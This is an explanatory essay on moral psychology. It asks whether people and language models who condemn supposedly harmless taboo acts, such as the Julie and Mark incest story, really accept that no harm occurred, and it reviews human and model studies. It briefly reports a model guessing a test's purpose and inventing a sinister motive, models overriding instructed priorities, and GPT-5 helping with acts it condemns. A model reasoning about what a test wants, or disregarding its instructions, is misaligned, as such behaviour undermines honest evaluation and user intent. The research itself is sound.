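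Many of the students in the third study by Royzman and colleagues seem to have thought this way. When students who said that breaking a moral norm is inherently wrong had to explain why, the most common kind of answer (70.8%) appealed to bad consequences on a wide scale. So a student can reject the no-harm-no-foul principle and appear to value rules for their own sake, even though she supports the rule because it prevents harm. The study's two acceptance questions would not have detected this, because they covered only harm to the siblings and the people close to them.

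### How closely perceived risk goes with condemnation

Stanley and colleagues tested the risk explanation in four online experiments with American participants. In Experiment 1, 238 people read a version of each classic story and rated, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that harmful consequences could have occurred, and then how wrong the behaviour was. People who saw more risk tended to judge the act more wrong. The correlation was 0.64 for the Julie and Mark story and 0.42 for the Jennifer story, so perceived risk accounts for about 41% and 18% of the variation in wrongness ratings, respectively.

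Stanley and colleagues altered the stories to make the wrongness ratings less lopsided, and in their version Julie and Mark were first cousins. They kept the cousins in Experiments 2a and 3, so none of their results for Julie and Mark are about siblings.

In Experiments 2a and 2b, participants also reported how disgusted, angry, sad, afraid and distressed they felt while reading. Experiment 2a, with 205 people, used the same two stories. Experiment 2b, with 200 people, used four new stories about sexual behaviour: one involving a man and his grandmother, one involving a hiker and a dead coyote, and two involving pairs of adult siblings. Each new story includes an explicit denial of harm or ill effects. The one about James and Holly ends, "Neither of them ever suffers any harm from doing this."

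| Story | Mean perceived risk (1–7) | Correlation of risk with wrongness | Correlation of disgust with wrongness | Risk with wrongness, holding disgust constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julie and Mark (cousins) | 4.26 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Jennifer | 5.17 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Man and grandmother | 4.80 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Hiker and coyote | 4.93 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| James and Holly (siblings) | 4.93 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
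| Ann and Bob (siblings) | 4.10 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

The last column does not appear in the paper. It follows from the published correlations by the standard formula for a partial correlation,

(*r*<sub>RW</sub> − *r*<sub>DW</sub> *r*<sub>RD</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>DW</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>RD</sub>²)),

where R is perceived risk, D is disgust and W is wrongness. It estimates how closely risk goes with condemnation among people who are equally disgusted.

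The four stories in Experiment 2b explicitly deny harm or ill effects, yet their perceived risk averaged between 4.1 and 4.9, above the scale's midpoint of 4. Explicit denials evidently do not persuade readers that an act was safe.

It is less clear what these readers were thinking. Some, like Ana, may not have believed the denial. Others may have inferred harm to families, since the denials cover only the people taking part (or, in the coyote story, the hiker). The rest may have accepted that all went well and judged the risk, as Cleo did. The wording of the question doesn't separate these responses, and Stanley and colleagues describe the rating in some places as the likelihood of *causing* harm and in others as the likelihood of harm "having occurred". They rightly present risk as a reason compatible with the provisos, but the ratings don't establish that participants accepted the provisos.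 The researchers also didn't present the same story with and without the denial, so the effect of adding one is unknown.

Disgust is the main rival explanation, and it correlated with wrongness more strongly than risk did in all six stories except the coyote one. Holding disgust constant leaves only a weak link between risk and wrongness in the Julie and Mark story (0.18), but a moderate one in the other five.

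This looks like the reverse of what Royzman and colleagues found, that belief about the relationship predicted condemnation better than disgust did. One likely cause is that Royzman and colleagues used an index of physical disgust, whereas Stanley and colleagues asked people how "disgusted" they felt. People also say they are disgusted by a corrupt politician, so part of the 0.80 may be moral disapproval measured twice.

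The order of the questions may have strengthened the correlation. In Experiments 1, 2a and 2b, participants always rated the likelihood of harm before they rated wrongness. Some of them may not have thought of harm until they were asked about it, and may then have judged the act with it in mind.

### What happens when readers are reminded of the risk

Experiment 3 tested whether thinking about possible harm changes people's moral judgement. Each of 636 people read one of the two classic stories. One group then read three ways the behaviour could have caused harm but had not. For Julie and Mark, the birth control could have failed, the sex could have damaged their relationship, or friends and family could have found out. The control group instead read three neutral ways events could have gone differently, such as a trip to Switzerland instead of France. Everyone then rated how wrong the behaviour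 was.

| Story | Mean wrongness after neutral list | Mean wrongness after harm list | Difference, with 95% confidence interval | Effect size (Cohen's *d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julie and Mark (cousins) | 4.57 | 5.04 | 0.47 (0.02 to 0.91) | 0.23 |
| Jennifer | 6.11 | 6.46 | 0.35 (0.08 to 0.62) | 0.29 |

People were randomly assigned to read one of the lists, so the harm list must have caused any real difference between the groups. The correlations could not establish causation. But both effects are small, and the interval for Julie and Mark almost reaches zero. Cohen's *d* expresses the difference in standard deviations. If the ratings were normally distributed, a *d* of 0.23 would mean that a random person from the harm group gave a higher rating than a random person from the control group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

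Small effects are unsurprising. Anyone who had already thought of the dangers would learn little from the list, and Jennifer's ratings were already close to the scale's maximum of 7. For the same reason, we can't tell from the experiment how much of the control group's condemnation was already based on perceived risk.

The harm list may also have worked in another way, since three harms in a row could suggest to participants that the researchers disapprove of the act. The study lacked a useful comparison group, one that read a list of three unpleasant but harmless details. Stanley and colleagues also did not ask these participants how risky they thought the behaviour was, so they could not confirm that the list made it seem riskier.

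Another problem with the list for Jennifer is that one of its three items contradicts the story. The item is that the dead person could have been carrying an unknown disease, but the story states that there was no risk of disease. Participants who took this item seriously had to disbelieve part of the story, so the effect for Jennifer may come partly from them, and not only from readers who accepted that she did no harm and condemned the risk she took.

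## Does the belief in harm produce the verdict or follow from it?

The belief in harm can both produce the verdict and follow from it. Readers judge an act more harshly when the story describes harm to other people. They also become more inclined to think an act wronged somebody if it breaks a taboo, even when the story mentions no victim. Psychologists disagree about which effect matters more, and about whether people ever condemn an act without seeing harm in it.

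### Three explanations of one correlation

Ben, for example, condemns Julie and Mark and expects them to be avoiding each other by age thirty. He may have pictured the estrangement first and condemned them because of it. He may instead have condemned them at once and then assumed that estrangement must follow. Or perhaps the story disgusted him, and his disgust led him both to condemn the act and to expect a bad ending.

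Now suppose that 100 people read the story and answer as follows (the figures are invented).

| | Condemn the act | Accept the act |
|---|---|---|
| Expect harm | 40 | 10 |
| Expect no harm | 10 | 40 |

The correlation here is 0.60, the same as the one Royzman and colleagues found between doubting that the relationship would survive and condemning the act. Each of Ben's three histories can produce this table:

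- Half the readers expect harm. Of these, 80% go on to condemn the act, compared with 20% of the rest.
- Half the readers condemn the act. Of these, 80% go on to infer harm, compared with 20% of the rest.
- Half the readers feel disgust. Each of them has an 89% chance of expecting harm and, separately, an 89% chance of condemning. For the other half, both chances are 11%.

To tell the patterns apart, a researcher has to change one factor directly and see whether the others change. If she could convince all 100 readers that no harm would follow, condemnations would drop from 50 to 20 under the first pattern and stay at 50 under the other two. The interviewer's counterargument in Royzman and colleagues' second study would have been such a test if it had changed the students' beliefs. It didn't, so their unchanged verdicts don't count against the first pattern.

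Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla (2007) explain in *Anger, disgust, and presumption of harm as reactions to taboo-breaking behaviors* why statistical controls don't solve the problem either. Haidt and Hersh had found that people's claims about harm did not predict their verdicts on sexual behaviour once the analysis controlled for their emotional reactions. They concluded that people made these claims afterwards, to justify a verdict based on emotion. But the same result would appear if people perceived harm first, were upset by it, and condemned the act because they were upset.

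### The theory that the mind supplies a victim

Kurt Gray and his colleagues developed the best-known theory in which the belief in harm produces the verdict. They call it dyadic morality, after the dyad, or pair, of someone who does harm and someone who suffers it. The theory holds that people recognise wrongdoing by comparing an act with a mental template in which one person intentionally hurts a vulnerable other. The closer the match, the more wrong the act seems. Gray, Young and Waytz write that "all moral transgressions are fundamentally understood as agency plus experienced suffering", a claim that *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy* (Pizarro, Tannenbaum and Uhlmann, 2012) quotes in order to dispute.

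The theory also says that a verdict can produce a belief in harm. If an act seems wrong but has no obvious victim, the mind automatically supplies one to complete the template, which Gray's group calls dyadic completion. A reader who is sure that Julie and Mark did something wrong will therefore tend to see someone as hurt by it, such as Julie, their parents, or perhaps the family as an institution. The new victim makes the act seem worse, which makes the harm seem more obvious, and so on.

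Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward tested completion in five studies, published in 2014 as *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition*. In the first, people judged whether various acts had a victim. They saw victims in supposedly harmless wrongs, especially when they had to answer quickly. The second and third studies tested whether such wrongs bring the concept of harm to mind, and the last two tested whether they make people perceive more suffering. All five favoured completion.

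The time-pressure result is hard to reconcile with Haidt's account. If people invent victims to defend a verdict, they should invent fewer when they have no time to think. Gray and his co-authors infer that people perceive harm intuitively and need effort to conclude that an act was harmless.

But a quick judgement of harm may still come after the verdict, only sooner than Haidt supposed. Completion starts from a sense that the act is wrong and ends with a victim, so these studies support the view that the belief in harm follows from the verdict at least as well as the view that it produces the verdict. People in a hurry may also use the word "victim" loosely, to mean that something bad happened.

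### When the story closes the gaps

Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla reached nearly the opposite conclusion about speed. In their first experiment, 94 psychology students read three stories, one about Julie and Mark, one about a necrophilia club whose members donate their bodies to it, and one about a scientist who eats a steak grown from human cells. Each story had three versions. In one nobody suffered, in another only the main characters did, and in the third other people did. Each student read each story in a different version.

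The harmless version of Julie and Mark rules out much more harm than the original. The siblings have no regrets, they later form successful long-term relationships with other people, and nobody ever finds out. Students still thought that the acts in the harmless versions did other people more harm than good. The mean rating was 6.07 on a scale from 1 (much more benefit) to 9 (much more harm), where 5 is neutral, and the mean for each of the three stories was above neutral. The difference from neutral is small, but it is hard to explain by gaps in the text.

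The experiment also provides evidence for the first pattern. Students judged the versions with harm to others most wrong, those with harm to the characters next, and the harmless versions least wrong. Because the researchers varied the harm, the difference must come from what the stories described. Stanley and colleagues' reminders of possible harms had a similar but weaker effect. The harm rating of 6.07 is harder to interpret, because students rated harm just after saying whether the act was right or wrong and may have chosen a rating to match.

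The second experiment used only the scientist and added versions in which she broke no taboo. Half the students had to remember a seven-digit number while they answered, and the other half only the number 1. The reasoning was that people occupied with a long number still react but have little capacity left to build justifications. If people infer harm to justify a reaction, the long number should reduce the harm they report without changing their verdicts.

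Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla had 182 students left after excluding 12 who misremembered the number. In the stories without harm, breaking the taboo raised the average wrongness rating from 5.29 to 6.39 out of 9. It also made students more likely to say that the scientist had violated other people's rights, which the paper calls symbolic harm. It did not significantly affect their ratings of actual harm or benefit to others.

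The overall test found no sign that the taboo's effect on symbolic harm differed between students with the easy number and those with the long one (*p* = 0.78). The effect was significant only in the easy-number group, which resembles the predicted result, but this can happen even when two groups barely differ, and the paper advises caution.

A third experiment, with 95 students after exclusions, dropped the harmful stories and asked about harm and benefit separately. This time the memory task did change the pattern, but Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla give conflicting accounts of how. In their abstract and discussion, they write that students presumed symbolic harm only when they were *not* distracted. In their results paragraph, they report the opposite, with a significant effect of the taboo only under distraction. One of these must be a mistake. If the printed statistics are right, distraction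 made people see more symbolic harm, as Gray would predict, and the paper's main evidence for after-the-fact justification disappears.

The evidence for an effect on symbolic harm is also weaker than the paper suggests. Ratings averaged 3.45 for the taboo story and 2.56 for the other, both towards the "not at all" end, and the paper reports *p* < 0.001. That test seems to use an error term meant for comparing two answers from the same person, although different people read the two stories. Recalculating from the published means and standard deviations, and assuming groups of equal size, gives *p* ≈ 0.04.

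Students judged the taboo act more wrong than the other one (6.12 against 5.27) but did not rate it as more harmful to other people (*p* = 0.67), a finding that doesn't depend on the memory task. If a belief about harm to others had produced the extra condemnation, that belief should have differed between the two groups. A defender of dyadic morality can answer that violating someone's rights is a way of hurting them. The students might also have thought that the scientist harmed herself, which the researchers asked about but left out of their analysis.

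### Anger or disgust as the common cause

In all three experiments, angrier students presumed more harm, while disgust had no separate link to presumed harm. Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla suggest that the act first makes people angry, either because cannibalism and incest usually involve a victim or because the thought of them is unpleasant. Since anger is normally a response to injury, they think angry people then presume harm even when they see none.

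In a follow-up, *Disgusting but harmless moral violations are perceived as harmful*, Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla (2011) again studied a taboo violation that they described as harmless to others. People presumed harm to the community, to nature and to the individual. The researchers report that this time a different emotion, disgust, statistically linked the taboo to the presumed harm.

The third pattern is plausible, but it is unclear which emotion is responsible. The statistics have the same weakness as Haidt and Hersh's, because a reader who notices harm and then feels angry or disgusted would produce the same link between emotion and harm. A better test would change how disgusted people feel without changing the story, and see whether both the verdict and the belief in harm shift.

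### Does all condemnation rest on harm?

Two groups of critics deny that the belief in harm produces the verdict. The first argues that suffering is not enough to make an act seem wrong, and is not always necessary. Most people accept that prison makes convicts suffer but do not think this makes every prison sentence immoral. They object to unjust suffering. The everyday word "harmful" blurs this distinction, because people seldom call an injury harmful or cruel unless they already think it undeserved. A strong correlation between "harmful" and "wrong" may therefore partly reflect their overlap in meaning.

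When questionnaires ask about pain and unfairness separately, unfairness usually predicts condemnation better. Impurity also predicts condemnation of a range of acts, including consensual incest, even when the analysis controls for perceived pain. These findings are correlations, since the questionnaires measure people's beliefs without changing them, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that harm underlies every verdict.

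Defenders of dyadic morality have two answers. One is that people see unfairness and impurity as leading to harm. A person who values purity, for example, may believe that incest damages the soul, or weakens the family and through it society. The other is that slow, explicit questionnaires are a poor way to measure perceived harm, because people can talk themselves out of a harm that they saw intuitively. The first answer is true of many people, but it broadens "harm" so much that it is hard to say what would count as a harmless wrong. The second is fair, and it applies equally to an acceptance check, which is also a slow, explicit question.

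Pizarro and colleagues argue instead that people judge acts largely as clues to character, and that an act can reveal character without harming anyone. In an experiment they describe, participants compared two men who had each just learned that a girlfriend was unfaithful. One beat her, and the other beat her cat. Participants thought beating the girlfriend was more harmful and the worse act, but that the man who beat the cat had the worse character.

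Both of those acts have victims, so the case shows only that judgements of character don't track the amount of harm. In another of their examples, which is closer to the harmless-taboo scenarios, people blame someone who bets that a natural disaster will happen within the year, although the bet cannot cause the disaster. A reader could similarly believe every assurance about Julie and Mark and still condemn them for being reckless or for taking their family too lightly.

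Pizarro and colleagues also see some common ground with Gray, since people may care about character in order to know who will be dangerous later. In one experiment, participants read about a candidate for chief executive who asked for an expensive marble table with his own face engraved on it. They thought him more likely to do the company serious damage. Pizarro and colleagues leave open whether judgements about character come mainly from such expectations. Even if they do, the expected harm would come from the person's later conduct and not from the act in the story. Someone could expect that harm and still agree that "Nobody was harmed by what Julie and Mark did", so it isn't the kind of harm inference that an acceptance check tests for.

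### What a failed acceptance check can establish

A failed acceptance check shows that the reader believes the act causes harm, but not that this belief produced her verdict. In the invented example, 50 of the 100 readers would fail the check under each of the three patterns, and 40 of those 50 would condemn the act. The first pattern is the only one in which some of them condemn it *because* they expect harm.

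Asking about harm before asking for the verdict is of limited help, because the reader may already have silently reached a verdict. If completion is as fast as Gray and his co-authors think, any belief in harm that came from the verdict will have formed before the question is asked.

The wording of the check can also affect who passes it. If the question is only whether anyone was harmed, a reader who thinks the act violated somebody's rights can pass. If the question is whether the act was "harmful", a reader who merely disapproves of it may fail. Asking whether anyone suffered or ended up worse off avoids some of this ambiguity.

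The same limits apply to a language model. If it condemns Julie and Mark and also predicts their estrangement, the prediction may have contributed to the verdict, or the model may have learned both separately from its training text. Researchers can, however, intervene more precisely on a model than on a student, by changing its belief about harm and checking whether its verdict changes.

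## What have language models said about harm in these scenarios?

Researchers have published very little about how language models assess harm in harmless-taboo scenarios. No study appears to have given a model the belief questions that Royzman and colleagues gave their students. The closest work had models rate the harm in such stories, but used the ratings to predict verdicts, not to test whether the models accepted the provisos. In other experiments, models rated harm in a mixture of harmful and harmless stories, or named the kind of wrong shown in a picture.

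### The dead-dog study

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, a 2025 preprint, reports two studies of OpenAI models. In the first, the researchers gave GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 harmless-taboo scenarios from research on moral dumbfounding. The models condemned the acts slightly less than people usually do and were less inclined to favour preventing them.

The researchers also found that "botherness", or how much an act bothers the respondent, predicted the models' ratings of wrongness, while perceived harm did not. They treat botherness as the counterpart of an emotional reaction in a system that has no emotional experience, and they conclude that the structure of human moral intuition can emerge from text alone.

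The dog scenario and the measures both resemble those in the 1993 study by Haidt, Koller and Dias, which included a story about a family that eats its dead pet dog. Participants said whether anyone was hurt, whether seeing the act would bother them, and whether someone should stop or punish it. Their verdicts also depended more closely on whether the act would bother them than on whether they thought it hurt anyone. Psychologists have retold that result for thirty years, so the models' training text very probably includes it. A model could reproduce the pattern because it has learned how people answer these questions, regardless of what it would infer about harm in an unfamiliar story.

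The models' answers may also be less similar to human answers than they seem. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study led by Matthew Grizzard that compared predictions from GPT-4o and an older model with the average ratings 940 people gave to 60 situations. The predictions were highly correlated with the human ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. This is possible because a correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, and it stays the same if one set is 20 points higher throughout.

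### Is its harm rating an acceptance check?

The same distinction matters for the harm ratings. Checking whether a model accepts that no harm occurred requires looking at how high it rates the harm, but the dead-dog regression tests whether that rating changes with the verdict.

The finding that "harm did not predict wrongness" doesn't show whether a model accepted that the acts were harmless. A model that rated the harm at 80 out of 100 in every story clearly wouldn't accept it, while a model that rated the harm at 0 every time would. The regression couldn't reveal a link between harm and the verdict for either model, because a rating that never changes can't predict anything. A researcher needs the average harm rating for each story to tell the two models apart.

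The ratings don't have to be perfectly constant for this problem to arise. If a researcher moves from a varied set of stories to one in which the standard deviation of the harm ratings is only a fraction *u* as large, a correlation of *r* shrinks to

*r*′ = *ur* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)),

assuming that the relationship is linear and equally tight throughout. With *u* = 0.25, a correlation of 0.60 falls to about 0.18. Harmless-taboo scenarios are likely to produce this kind of narrow range, because their authors tried to hold harm at zero. Models may narrow it further. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) lists limited variance among the weaknesses that earlier researchers found in models' moral answers.

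Harm could also affect the verdict *through* bother. Take a model whose wrongness ratings correlate 0.80 with bother and 0.56 with harm, while harm and bother correlate 0.70 (all invented figures). A regression that includes both predictors gives harm a standardised coefficient of

(0.56 − 0.80 × 0.70) / (1 − 0.70²) = 0,

although harm and wrongness are fairly strongly correlated. Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla made the same point about Haidt and Hersh's findings in people.

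What a harm rating means also depends on how the question was worded. If the dead-dog study used the 1993 wording, a model could answer that nobody was hurt and, if asked, also answer that the family had risked illness. If the question was how "harmful" the act was, a high rating might reflect only disapproval, as it can in people.

If the model gave its ratings in one conversation, its earlier answers could have influenced the later ones and made them agree more. That would tend to create a link between harm and the verdict, so it is unlikely to be the reason for finding none. But it could exaggerate the link between bother and the verdict.

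In the second study, the researchers tested GPT-5 in an agentic mode, in which a model carries out tasks for a user. GPT-5 consistently condemned the acts but often helped with them when asked directly. It always refused in a control scenario with explicit malicious intent. The researchers see the model's willingness to help with acts it condemns as a challenge for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

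The gap could also be weak evidence that GPT-5 accepted the provisos. Developers train models to refuse requests that would hurt somebody, so a model that expected serious harm should have refused more often. But the control scenario also included stated malice, which is an obvious cue to refuse. A request for help with a strange but legal act may contain no such cue, even if the model would predict bad consequences when asked.

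### Adding disgust to a model

The dead-dog study observed how ratings varied together. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) instead tried to change a model's emotional state and measured the effect on its moral ratings. They used fairly small models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families, whose published weights let researchers alter a model's internal computation as well as its prompt.

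The researchers induced disgust in two ways. In-context priming adds a persona, a short scene or other text to the prompt that leads the model to simulate the feeling. Representation-level steering leaves the prompt unchanged and replaces an internal state *h* with *h* + *αv* while the model computes its answer, where *v* is a list of numbers that encodes disgust and *α* sets the strength. In their written reasoning, primed models tended to discuss the emotion calmly, while steered models wrote in an emotional tone.

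The moral stories covered harm, fairness and purity. Some described cruelty or cheating, some came from Wheatley and Haidt's 2005 experiment on disgust, and others involved a temptation to be dishonest. One purity story was a single sentence about a man who cooks and eats his dog after a car kills it.

Each prompt contained one story and one statement, and the model chose its level of agreement on a five-point scale. Separate statements covered wrongness, punishment, harm, consequences, and whether the model would do the same thing. For each story, Tak and colleagues averaged the first two ratings into a condemnation score and the next two into a harm score:

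condemnation = ½ (wrongness + punishment)

harm score = ½ (harm + consequences)

They then measured the rank correlation between the two scores across stories, which shows whether a model condemns stories more when it rates them as more harmful.

They were, in every model family, most clearly among the very harmful stories. Disgust reliably raised condemnation overall, but the link between harm and condemnation mostly remained, especially in models that wrote out their reasoning.

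That persistence is consistent with two explanations of how disgust works. If disgust added half a point of condemnation to every story without changing the harm scores, the stories would stay in the same order and the rank correlation would be unchanged, but the added condemnation would have nothing to do with harm. If disgust also raised every harm score by the same amount, the correlation would still be unchanged, but the added condemnation might come entirely from perceived harm.

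Telling these apart requires knowing whether disgust raised the harm scores. Some psychologists have proposed that disgust makes people see more harm, and that this is why disgusted people condemn more. Tak and colleagues mention this proposal, but their planned comparisons were of condemnation under disgust and of harm scores under sadness.

Because each statement had its own prompt, a model's verdict could not influence its harm rating, which is an advantage over collecting the ratings together in a conversation. But the harm score averages two ratings, which can hide whether a model accepts that no harm occurred. A model that strongly denies that the act did harm (1) and strongly agrees that it will have bad consequences (5) gets a harm score of 3, the same as a model that is neutral on both.

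Most of these stories also don't state that no harm occurred, so the model has no such claim to accept. The dog story makes clear that the man didn't kill his pet. It doesn't mention disease, a family, or whether anyone finds out, so a model can expect harm from all of these without doubting the text.

### Do the two studies disagree?

Harm did not predict wrongness in the dead-dog study, but it was closely associated with condemnation in *Sparks of Rationality*. A single model could produce both results, although they look contradictory.

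Imagine a model that gives these ratings out of 5 (the figures are invented):

| Story | Harm | Condemnation |
|---|---|---|
| Torturing a cat | 5 | 5 |
| Beating a child | 5 | 5 |
| Robbing a pensioner | 5 | 4 |
| Eating a dead pet | 1 | 4 |
| Cleaning a toilet with a flag | 1 | 3 |
| Eating discarded flesh from a laboratory | 1 | 2 |

Across all six stories, the rank correlation between harm and condemnation is 0.80. In the last three, the harm rating is always 1, so it can't explain why the model condemns one act more than another. Bother is a plausible explanation. A researcher who used all six stories would therefore report that condemnation follows harm, but would report the opposite after using only the last three.

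The analyses differ as well. Tak and colleagues report a simple correlation between harm and condemnation, while the dead-dog researchers compare harm with bother as predictors. As the regression above shows, a predictor can correlate substantially with an outcome and still have a coefficient of zero in the same data. Also, one team studied large commercial systems and the other studied small ones.

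The two results would contradict each other only if they came from the same stories, models and analysis. A useful first step would be to compute the correlation in *Sparks of Rationality* for the purity stories alone. If it remained strong, and the harm ratings varied enough to make that informative, it would be evidence against the idea that these models condemn taboo acts without regard to harm.

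### When models call a purity violation harm

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide another kind of evidence in *MM-MoralBench*, where they asked vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to identify the sort of wrong involved. The current version covers 27 models, including GPT-5.

The benchmark follows moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care (kindness and suffering), sanctity (purity and contamination), fairness, loyalty, authority and liberty. Most harmless-taboo scenarios fall under sanctity. Yan and colleagues started with 116 descriptions of moral violations that psychologists had tested on people. A language model wrote ten variants of each, and the team turned these into pictures with a speech bubble for the main character. In one task, the tested model chose either the foundation the character had violated or "not morally wrong".

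The models classified violations of the other foundations as care or fairness violations more often than people did. They also frequently classified such violations as acceptable or as outside morality. The table compares human ratings of the original descriptions with the results for GPT-5, which had the highest overall score.

| Foundation violated | Mean human wrongness (0–4) | People who call it wrong | GPT-5 accuracy over all tasks |
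|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 2.79 | 93.8% | 82.7% |
| Fairness | 2.80 | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| Loyalty | 1.99 | 82.1% | 69.7% |
| Authority | 2.34 | 89.9% | 72.4% |
| Sanctity | 2.81 | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Liberty | 2.57 | 91.6% | 78.1% |

(Accuracy is the average over three tasks: judging whether an act is wrong, naming the foundation, and choosing between an acceptable and an unacceptable line of dialogue. Random guessing would score 38.1%.)

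People rated the sanctity violations as the most wrong, by a tiny margin, and GPT-5 handled these worst. Yan and colleagues suggest that training data focuses on harm and individual rights. If so, a model may tend to interpret a sanctity violation as harming someone, much as people do according to Gray's theory of dyadic completion. Such a model might condemn Julie and Mark because it infers that someone was harmed.

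The relabelling doesn't show that this happens. A model that chooses "care" may have picked the nearest familiar word without identifying anyone who suffered. Models could give only one answer per scene, though a scene can involve both impurity and suffering. The scenes weren't designed to be harmless, so "care" may sometimes be a sensible choice, and "fairness" doesn't imply that anyone was hurt. The comparison with people also averages all the models, including some that did little better than chance and tended to favour particular answer positions.

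A model could represent the scene as impure internally and still pick "care" from the list. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports that other researchers have recovered moral foundations from a model's internal activity with a simple linear calculation.

In one of the benchmark's examples, a model does infer a sinister motive that the scene doesn't show. A man on a train says that he will take the seat next to a woman. The reference answer is that this is not wrong, and the standard version of Qwen3-VL-8B gave the same answer. The version that writes out its reasoning before answering noted that the picture showed no aggression or harassment. It then raised the possibility that the man had a predatory intention, and concluded that his behaviour was wrong.

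Part of that reasoning was about the test itself. The model wrote that "the image is likely meant to highlight a problematic attitude". Like the student who works out what the interviewer wants, the model tried to infer the purpose of the test, but it concluded that it was supposed to find something wrong. A respondent who reads a harmless-taboo scenario as a test of moral alertness could infer harm for the same reason. The train scene only illustrates how such an inference can appear in written reasoning, because the scene breaks no taboo and contains no proviso.

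### What researchers have asked newer models

Research on the models of 2026 has mostly measured what they will do rather than what they believe about a story. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports on a benchmark of user requests that would break a moral rule. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of the requests that violated a duty-based principle, while Grok 4.2 carried out ethically charged requests that other models refused. Because models differ this much, results from the three OpenAI models in the dead-dog study may not generalise to others. But whether a model complies with a request doesn't establish whether it expects harm.

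*CORDA* (2026) comes closer to the problem of stipulation. It gave models an explicit order of priorities and tested whether they applied it to dilemmas in which one person's death saves five. The models usually followed the order when the choice was to pull a lever that diverts the danger. They overrode it more often in the transplant case, where one person must die so that five patients can have his organs. Depending on the model, the instruction failed to change the answer in 14.0% to 27.4% of cases, sometimes even when the model could state the relevant priority.

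The researchers attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to avoid outputs that resemble harm. In harmless-taboo scenarios, a model may similarly be able to repeat "nobody was harmed" without using it to reach a verdict. The comparison isn't exact, because a priority order is an instruction about what to value and a proviso is a statement about what happened. The transplant result might even involve an inference about harm. A model could fully understand the instruction and still resist it because it expects patients to avoid hospitals where surgeons kill people for organs.

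Evidence of what recent models say directly about harm is almost entirely anecdotal. Opper's *Is incest morally wrong?* records one debate among six models, which were told to assume consenting adults using protection. Four voted that incest under those conditions is not wrong. GPT-5.4 voted that it is, and part of its argument was about the rule rather than the individual case: "A moral rule can be justified because the class of cases is structurally dangerous".

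GPT-5.4 could make that argument while accepting that a particular couple came to no harm, so checking only whether it accepts that the couple was unharmed would miss the argument. Elsewhere in the answer, it disputed the assumptions by questioning whether relatives can freely consent. The prompt did not stipulate that nobody would be harmed, so GPT-5.4's prediction of damage to the family addressed a question the prompt had left open. GPT-5.4 wrote the answer to defend a vote it had already cast, so the answer doesn't show whether any of these harms influenced the vote.

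## Why might a model doubt the stipulation, and is doubt a mistake?

At least four things might make a model doubt that nobody was harmed. Its training text probably describes incest mostly as damaging. It may rely on what it has learned even when the prompt describes an exception. Its developers have trained it to be cautious about harm, and it may mistake the story for a real user's situation. There is good evidence that learned knowledge can override a prompt, but much less for the other explanations, and almost none of the evidence comes from harmless-taboo scenarios. Doubt is a mistake if the scenario's author has stipulated that no harm occurred, but it is often reasonable if somebody is merely claiming it.

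### What training text says about the act

People write about sex between siblings mainly when it becomes known, in court reports, clinical case studies and memoirs of abuse. A couple like Julie and Mark, who tell nobody, leave no written record. Linguists use the term "reporting bias" for a gap between how often something appears in text and how likely it is in the world. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) applies the term to events too obvious to mention, and secrecy should have a similar effect.

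The effect could be large. Suppose, using invented figures, that 300 of every 1,000 such encounters do harm, and that people write about 10% of the harmful ones but only 0.5% of the harmless ones. That gives 30 accounts of harmful encounters and 3.5 of harmless ones, so about 90% of the accounts describe harm even though only 30% of the encounters caused any.

How often two things appear together in training text affects what a model learns. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined simple facts, such as which currency a country uses, in models whose training text is public. The more often the two names occurred together, the closer the model's internal encoding of the relation came to a simple linear rule (a correlation of 0.82). Frequent pairings can also lead a model away from the correct answer. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and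 Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), models had to find one word that combines with three others. In a puzzle whose answer was "fair", they favored nature words such as "snow" and "sky", apparently because these often occur near the words in the puzzle.

Neither study concerns harm. A model could closely associate "incest" with "abuse" without expecting abuse in a story that describes two willing adults. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often training text links the taboo acts in these stories with harm. Training text also includes decades of articles that retell the story of Julie and Mark and describe it as harmless, which should make a model more likely to accept that no harm occurs in that story.

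### When the prompt conflicts with learned knowledge

A general association matters less if a model can set it aside when a prompt describes an exception. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested how well six models do this. They first identified what each model believed about a question, such as what carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. They then gave it a passage that agreed with its belief, contradicted it plausibly (Mars's gravity made the grooves) or contradicted it absurdly (a dance party did).

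When models only had to copy a sentence from a passage, it made little difference whether the passage contradicted their beliefs. When they had to infer an answer from the passage, with explicit instructions to ignore their own beliefs, all six did worse on the contradictory passages. GPT-5.2, the strongest, was about 31 percentage points less accurate on absurd passages than on ones it agreed with. A model may therefore correctly report that Julie and Mark felt closer afterwards, which it can copy from the story, and still rely on its general knowledge when asked whether they were harmed.

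Text in a prompt can also override what a model knows. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 plausible passages that contradicted its knowledge, and told it to disregard them and answer from what it knew. The passages still cut its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%. The model seems to mix what it reads with what it knows, even when told to use only one.

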